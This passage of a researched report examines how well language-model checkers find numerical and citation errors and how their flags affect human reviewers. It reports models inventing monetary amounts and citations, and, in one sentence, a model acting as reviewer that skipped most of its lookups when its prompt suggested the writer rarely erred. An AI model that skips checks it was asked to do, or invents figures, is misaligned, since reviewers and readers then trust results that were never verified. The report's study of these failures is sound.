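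The share of flags counted as correct also depends on the judge. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, two models judged the problems that o3 reported in 245 withdrawn papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 55% of them, o3 itself accepted 37%, and precision was 29.5% when both had to agree. The Black Spatula Project's developers estimate their system's false-alarm rate at about 10%.

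In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 30 unaltered preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. This measure is generous because ambiguous flags count towards the total but not as false. The rate also varied widely by kind of flag. Only 3% of the flags about general issues were false, compared with 30% of those about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers used the mathematics module of their own review system, Skepthical, to judge the mathematics flags, and the module could have wrongly marked some of them as false.

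### How many errors they find

To measure recall, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in the same 30 preprints. Each altered copy contained at most one error each in the numbers, mathematics, citations and general content. The numerical errors ranged from a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body to swapped digits and percentages that added up to more than 100. The table shows the share of numerical errors that each system found in the astrophysics preprints and in the machine learning preprints. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the detailed prompt contained 978 lines of checking instructions. Claude Code is a version of the Claude model that can run programs and open files.

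| System | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% / 56% | 79% / 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42% / 42% | 91% / 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% / 4% | 58% / 58% |

Skepthical found 80% and 91% of the errors. Each percentage is based on about 45 errors and could be off by 6 to 19 points, so the top scores are too close to rank.

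The instructions clearly affected what Claude Code did, though. In the astrophysics test, it wrote no programs with the short prompt, although it could have, and wrote and ran 21 with the detailed one. It could also download the papers a preprint cited, but never did, even with the detailed prompt. Skepthical always retrieves them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning the advantage disappeared, probably because the models had already been trained on that literature. As in Lijo's experiment, having a program require the calculations and lookups is safer.

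Instructions also affect how well weaker models detect errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a test of two downloadable models on 145 verified errors. A prompt to verify the paper raised overall detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. With an ordinary prompt, one model found at most 3% of the contradictory numbers and the other at most 36%.

Errors that take expert knowledge to spot are harder to find than inconsistent numbers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a set of 713 paper-error pairs, by having models rewrite passages in machine-learning papers so that a key claim no longer held. They then asked five models for the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, listing the right passage in its first three suggestions 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1% of the time. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which also uses GPT-5,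 found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in five of their own papers, and 66.7% of the mathematical ones. The planted errors included simple miscalculations and wrong citations as well as mistakes in difficult mathematics.

Missing information is even harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important sentences. GPT-5.5 then caught 71 errors for about $0.30 per paper, and the weakest system, a commercial tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. A numerical check likewise can't test a figure that the writer left out.

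Pooling the results of all the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Combining models helped much more here than it did for rough estimates, because a reviewer can keep every error that any model finds, whereas averaging estimates doesn't remove the error they share. But the false alarms add up too. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check how many of the others were right.

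It is less clear whether running one model repeatedly helps. Litvak found no additional errors by running each general-purpose model three times. But on SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in four.

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so later ones may find more.

### Why real and seeded errors give different results

Real errors have already got past the authors and often the reviewers, so they tend to be hard for people to find. Researchers usually learn of them from corrections or retractions, which cover only the errors that someone noticed. When researchers seed errors themselves, they know exactly what they changed, but they also choose the mix of error types. The numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues seeded mostly contradicted something else in the paper. A checker that scored 91% on their test could still miss an invented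 growth rate that appears only once, because it contradicts nothing else in the paper. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a score on seeded errors can't be converted into the share of real errors that a checker would find.

Seeded errors aren't always easier to find, as the 39.1% on FLAWS shows. The scoring can matter as much as the source of the errors. In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues used only the 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass, and PAT found 26 (89.7%). These results aren't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had found 62.6% in four runs.

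Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any description logically equivalent to the official error, while the original scoring was stricter. Such choices can change a score a great deal. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded o3's answers on the 245 withdrawn papers, it credited o3 with finding the known error in 80.4% of them, compared with 50.2% when o3 graded the same answers. Newer models may also have seen the retraction notices in training.

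The comparison between PAT and a single pass of Gemini is fairer because both used the same model, errors and scoring, but it measures only recall. In surveys of authors who had used an earlier version of PAT on their own papers, 56% at one conference and 65% at another found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

An organisation choosing a checker should test it on its own kind of document, using past reports with known corrections as well as seeded errors. The test should include some invented figures that contradict nothing else in the text, because the published tests contain few of them.

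### Numerical claims in public debate

CheckThat! is a yearly competition in automated fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on claims that involve quantities or dates, collected from fact-checking websites. For each claim, entrants received evidence and 20 lines of reasoning by GPT-4o mini, each with its own verdict. Their systems had to rank the lines of reasoning and decide whether the claim was true, false or "conflicting".

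*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes an entry that used a model with 7 billion parameters. In English, the model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number up to 100, were 88.8 on false claims, 72.4 on true ones and only 12.7 on conflicting ones. According to the paper, the model saw the claim and a proposed verdict during training but not the evidence, so it was judging little more than how plausible the claim sounded. This worked fairly well for false claims but failed when the evidence was mixed, as it often is with statistics in political debate.

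Splitting claims into simpler parts lowered the average score from 58.98 to 55.79, though it ought to have helped. One possible reason is that each part kept the whole claim's verdict as its label during training. If half of a claim is true and half is false, labelling both halves "conflicting" trains the model on two wrong labels.

The three English scores also average 57.98, not the reported 58.98. The difference matters because their other method, which uses word statistics and the overlap between numbers, averaged 58.78. If the average is wrong, that simpler method did better on this measure, but if one of the three scores is a misprint, the reported ranking is still correct.

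In Arabic, their best system averaged 84.85, but the test contained no conflicting claims. These results come from one team using small models and are weak evidence of what a leading model with web search could do.

### Invented figures in financial text

A model that invents figures makes more work for any checker, and training it on financial text can make it more prone to invent them. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had four versions of Mistral-7B, a small older model, summarise financial passages from a set of 240. They counted the summaries that included an amount of money not found in the passage.

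| Version of the model | Summaries with an invented amount |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% |
| Trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples, including financial questions and calculations | 90.8% |

The extra training in calculation made the model more likely to invent amounts. When a passage contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented one 0.8% of the time, while the versions with overall rates of 82.5% and 90.8% did so at least 90% of the time. Li and Liu argue that calculating is a different skill from leaving a number out when the source has none. Their abstract gives 98% for the last version in the table, but the detailed results give 90.8%. Comparing related figures would catch this mismatch too.

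The trained models often repeated the same amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", in summaries of unrelated passages. A revenue of $3.3 billion is reasonable for a large company, so comparing it with a rough estimate would not expose the error. A program could catch the error by searching the source passage for every number in the summary, or by counting how often the same amount appears in summaries of different companies. The study doesn't show how often leading models invent amounts, but its results are a reason to test a specialised financial model before trusting its numbers.

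### Consultants' reports

Consulting firms have published reports with faults that numerical checks would mostly miss. Deloitte's 2025 report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited research papers that do not exist. The faults that critics exposed in KPMG and PwC reports in 2026 were mostly false citations and invented claims about organisations.

These reports needed someone to open the sources. A program can confirm that each cited work exists, and a model can then compare the work with the claim, as Skepthical does. The comparison is far from reliable, since Skepthical found only about half of the planted citation errors across the two fields. But many of those errors were subtle misquotations of real papers, and a paper that doesn't exist should be much easier to catch.

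### Implausible numbers that someone caught

A person exposed the wrong water figure for Cerrillos with a rough estimate. Language models have found two similarly large errors in scientific papers.

One error was in a 2018 AI conference paper, which gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of texts. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged the figure because the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs, and a human reviewer confirmed the error. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from GPT-5's training. If GPT-5 had learned the wrong size, the checker would have raised a false alarm with the same confidence, so such a flag needs a source.

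Gemini 2.5 Pro found the other in a materials science paper in SPOT. The paper gave the surface area of a compound as 1,606 square centimetres per gram, and Gemini flagged the unit as a mistake for square metres, which are 10,000 times larger. Son and colleagues agreed that it was probably a typing error, because every other compound in the family had a surface area thousands of times greater. It was the only genuine error flagged in their two case studies that was not on the official list.

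In the same paper, o3 flagged a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid. The recommended range was 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, but the experiments used 0.2, at least 12 times as much. Both figures were correct. The recommended range was for the final mixture, and 0.2 was the concentration of the acid before it was added, but the researchers had not written out the dilution. Recording what each concentration referred to would have shown the need to look for a dilution step before comparing them.

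## Whether the checks help human reviewers

o3 flagged two correct acid concentrations as contradictory, and it took experts to work out that the flag was wrong. Reviewers have to decide whether each flag is right, and a checker helps them only if they accept the correct flags and dismiss the false alarms. Several experiments measure how well people judge a model's work, with and without help, but few involve quick numerical tests.

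### How well people find errors unaided

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. Llama 3.1 70B had produced the analyses, and the participants read a plain-English account of each one instead of the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the top three reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

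They still found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. One analysis was meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Nobody noticed that another analysis, meant to maximise sales, never considered raising activities such as advertising above past levels, although spotting that takes no training in statistics.

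A third analysis used mean squared error to choose between two forecasting methods, and the better one scored 133,936,095. Few readers can tell whether that is good, partly because it is in squared units of sales. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so readers could compare it with sales in an ordinary week. A checker that tracks units could add the square root automatically.

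People do better when they can see the correct number. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category.

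Participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen displayed those rules. Gaps in knowledge also caused false alarms. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A checker would probably help these reviewers most by explaining what a figure should include, since they can already spot most copying errors.

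Seeing three wrong figures at the start didn't make people more careful with the rest. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't help either, perhaps because it was small and most people had little hope of winning it. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical people accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones.

Readers of ordinary news articles have no source table to check the numbers against. Appelman's *Numbers in News Articles* describes an experiment in which several of the 300 participants struggled to recognise maths errors they had just read. Participants who thought they had seen an error rated the article and its source lower, whether or not the article contained one.

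### How often people check

The professionals in Virk and Liu's survey and the people who reviewed the emissions tables knew they were supposed to look for errors. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked what people do when they aren't expected to look for errors. They surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to the question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates may well be lower.

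A quarter of the 890 respondents mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which is an informal sanity check. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when an error doesn't look wrong. The exposure estimate in the black plastic study was such an error, because few readers know roughly how many nanograms of a flame retardant to expect.

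People who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would have used up the time they were trying to save. Some had checked at first and stopped after a run of good results. A model acting as the reviewer in "Counting the Bandages" likewise skipped most of its lookups when its prompt listed a low error rate for the writer.

Warnings do little to make people check a language model's calculations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's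 maths, and others blamed the time limit.

Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In a study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, feedback after every item and cash for correct answers made people defer less to a faulty AI, but some deference remained. The reduction was larger than Beck and colleagues achieved with their bonus. An organisation that wants reviewers to stay alert should probably tell them promptly which errors they missed.

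### What a model's help changes

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's work help people most. They built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, the model was correct 87.7% of the time and a typical person 75.1%.

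The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident. The model was right about only 60.5% of these, and people did better. Different groups of people saw different parts of the model's work, and the table gives each group's accuracy.

| What people saw | Where the model's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (could be chance) |
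| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| All of that, with the model's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Verdict and confidence only | Significantly better than unaided | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Verdict only | Significantly better than unaided | Worse, but could be chance |
| Arguments for two opposing verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

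People clearly relied too much on the model's verdict only when they also saw its reasoning or confidence. Quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, possibly because a quotation can be accurate and useful even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Showing quotations was the only display that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3%.

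The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's figures for unaided accuracy are inconsistent. The paper reports 69.3% on the 280 sentences, but the two unaided scores in its table average about 67.4% when weighted by how often the model was right. The gain is roughly four points if the first figure is correct, or six if the second is.

Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was highest, at 91.3%, when the researchers accepted the model's verdict on sentences where it was confident and, for the rest, took a majority vote of people who had quotations.

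In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of help. People answering questions about science, long texts, facts and deception saw the two answers that GPT-5 mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

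People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, because the suggestions didn't make people measurably less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

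Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and ask people mainly about the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that people could answer with a web search but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions, though each group had few questions. A checker could apply this method to a Fermi estimate by asking the reviewer only about the factor it is least sure of.

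### A case where showing the verdict helped

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that partly involves amounts of money. A court can issue a default judgment when someone who is sued never responds. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking whether a company that buys old debts has met more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

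The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, first retrieves the relevant pages and picks out quotations and tables. A program checks whether each one appears in the case file and discards any that don't. The model then writes a verdict of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations and tables, and the reviewer can open the original page.

In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the requirements, and took 26% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when judging whether documents supported the stated debt balance. They also caught 94% of violations of the requirement that the company ask for no more than it originally claimed, compared with 61% for unaided students. Readers can work out the counts behind these results from the published rates.

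| Requirement | Unaided: defects caught | Unaided: false alarms | With assistant: defects caught | With assistant: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents support the balance | 11 of 14 | 26 | 12 of 14 | 9 |
| Request doesn't exceed the claim | 11 of 18 | 13 | 17 of 18 | 18 |

Nearly all of the 62% reduction came from fewer false alarms, and the students caught only one more real defect. On the other requirement they caught six more defects but also raised five more false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An organisation that cares mainly about missed errors would value the second result far more, although the first is better on accuracy alone.

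Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students got right. The students were new to this kind of review and had ten minutes per case, so the results may differ for court staff.

### When overreliance outweighs the benefit

The legal assistant displayed a verdict with reasons, as did two of the three displays that led people astray in Jain and colleagues' study. An important difference is how often the verdicts were right. The legal assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while the fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of the sentences that people reviewed. If a model is right with probability q, the average effect of its help is:

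change in accuracy = q × gain where it is right − (1 − q) × loss where it is wrong

Suppose a model's verdict raises reviewers' accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, reviewers gain an average of 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 20 = 11.5 points. If it is right 60% of the time, they gain only 1 point, and below about 57% they do worse than they would without the model.

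The same display can therefore suit one numerical check and not another. A flag from a program that has redone a multiplication is almost always right if the inputs and formula are right, so a plain verdict should do little harm. Flags from a rough estimate are much less reliable. In the earlier example of a report with 5% wrong figures, only 30% of the flags were correct, even with well-calibrated intervals. With the gains and losses assumed here, telling reviewers that every flagged figure is wrong would lower their accuracy on those figures by 9.5 points. For these flags, it is safer to show the estimate and its inputs and let the reviewer decide.

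### Teams that reproduced published research

General help from a chatbot can also make reviewers worse at finding serious errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

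| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Major errors were those that could affect the study's conclusions, such as a mistake in how the researchers defined a variable. The human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as the AI-assisted teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Their differences in minor errors and in reproduction could be due to chance.

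It is not clear why the teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major errors. In later interviews, members of these teams said they had used it for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and had kept control of the conceptual work. They may have spent time using ChatGPT that the other teams spent reading the code, but there is no way to confirm this from the trial.

The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at events between February and November 2024. Current models can work on code for hours without help, so the 37% is badly out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. The drop in major errors found may last longer if it comes from how people divide their attention, although newer models would also find more of the errors themselves. The trial tested a chatbot that answered requests, not a checker that gives reviewers a list of flags with calculations.

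### No direct test of numerical checks

No published trial appears to have measured how many wrong figures reviewers catch when they are given a model's rough estimate or units check. Existing experiments tested tasks that only partly resemble this one, and all the models they used are more than a year old.

| Study | What people reviewed | Numerical? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Analyses of sales data | Yes, but mostly the methods | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) |
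| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures, with the source table | Yes | None; the researchers wrote the figures |
| Jain and colleagues | Factual sentences | Not specifically | Google DeepMind's fact-checker (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions from several fields | Not specifically | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
| Worledge and colleagues | Debt cases | Partly: amounts and dates | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Data and code of published studies | Yes | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (2024) |

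The closest evidence is older and involves no language model. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016), Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman had people recruited online write short sentences to make figures from news articles easier to grasp, using ratios, ranks or a change of unit. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, adding these sentences made readers substantially better at remembering figures, estimating ones they hadn't read, and spotting figures that the researchers had altered.

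A language model could write such sentences for every large number in a report. If one had given the wrong water figure for Cerrillos in litres per person per day, most readers would have seen that nobody could live on so little. But the comparison has to fit the context. In a small study described in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023), users faulted automatic comparisons most often for not doing so.

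A proper trial would plant wrong figures in reports and give some reviewers no help, some a model's verdict, and some a model's calculation or estimate without a verdict. It would have to count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct figures they reject. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a design that would suit such a trial. The researchers show people a model's reasoning in several formats and rotate planted errors among the formats, so they can compare formats on the same problems, with and without errors.

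### How to present a flag

Until someone runs that trial, the choice of display has to rest on the neighbouring evidence. For a rough estimate, Jain and colleagues' results favour showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict. A flag on the Cerrillos figure could look like this:

```
Reported:    5,097,946 litres a year, about 88,000 residents
Per person:  5,097,946 / 88,000 / 365 = 0.16 litres a day
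Compare:     average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day
```

Dividing an analysis into clear steps also seems to help. When Virk and Liu showed a second group of professionals analyses divided this way, eight out of nine noticed the analysis that tested only a single price, compared with five out of ten in the original survey. When every step also listed two alternative methods, only four out of nine noticed. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest leaving optional detail out of a flag. Clearer steps didn't substantially improve detection of any other flaw.

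Each input should link to its source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. Links don't prevent every mistake, since people still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

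Reviewers can make their own estimate before seeing the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision reduced overreliance. But people may still change their answer after hearing the machine's. Scientific American describes a simulated drone mission in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters, mostly correctly, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. They changed their minds in most of the cases where it disagreed.

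Asking reviewers for an estimate also takes time, and people often dislike measures that force them to think. A rough range is often enough, since someone who knows only that a town's water use should be in the billions of litres can still reject a figure in the millions.

Asking reviewers about assumptions may be a less demanding alternative. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them about the assumptions behind the plan before they judged the draft reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked. A numerical version might be to ask reviewers which input they trust least, but nobody seems to have tested this.

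Requiring reviewers to correct errors can also make them reject fewer figures. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures, as the abstract stresses, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and time spent.

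Requiring reviewers to enter a correct value when they flag a figure may be useful if false alarms do more harm than missed errors. Otherwise, reviewers should be able to flag a figure with one click and leave the correct value for later. A checker could also fill in its own correction for the reviewer to approve, but a wrong correction would then be as easy to accept as a right one.

General warnings are a poor substitute for flags on specific numbers. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked being told repeatedly that AI makes mistakes. They preferred direct instructions to verify the results, and some wanted to know how. A flag can give reviewers an exact instruction, such as to look up the electricity price on page 4.

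A display that helps new reviewers may stop helping once they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who now had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help. An organisation can check for this by occasionally giving experienced reviewers a report with deliberate errors and no flags, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who have the checker.
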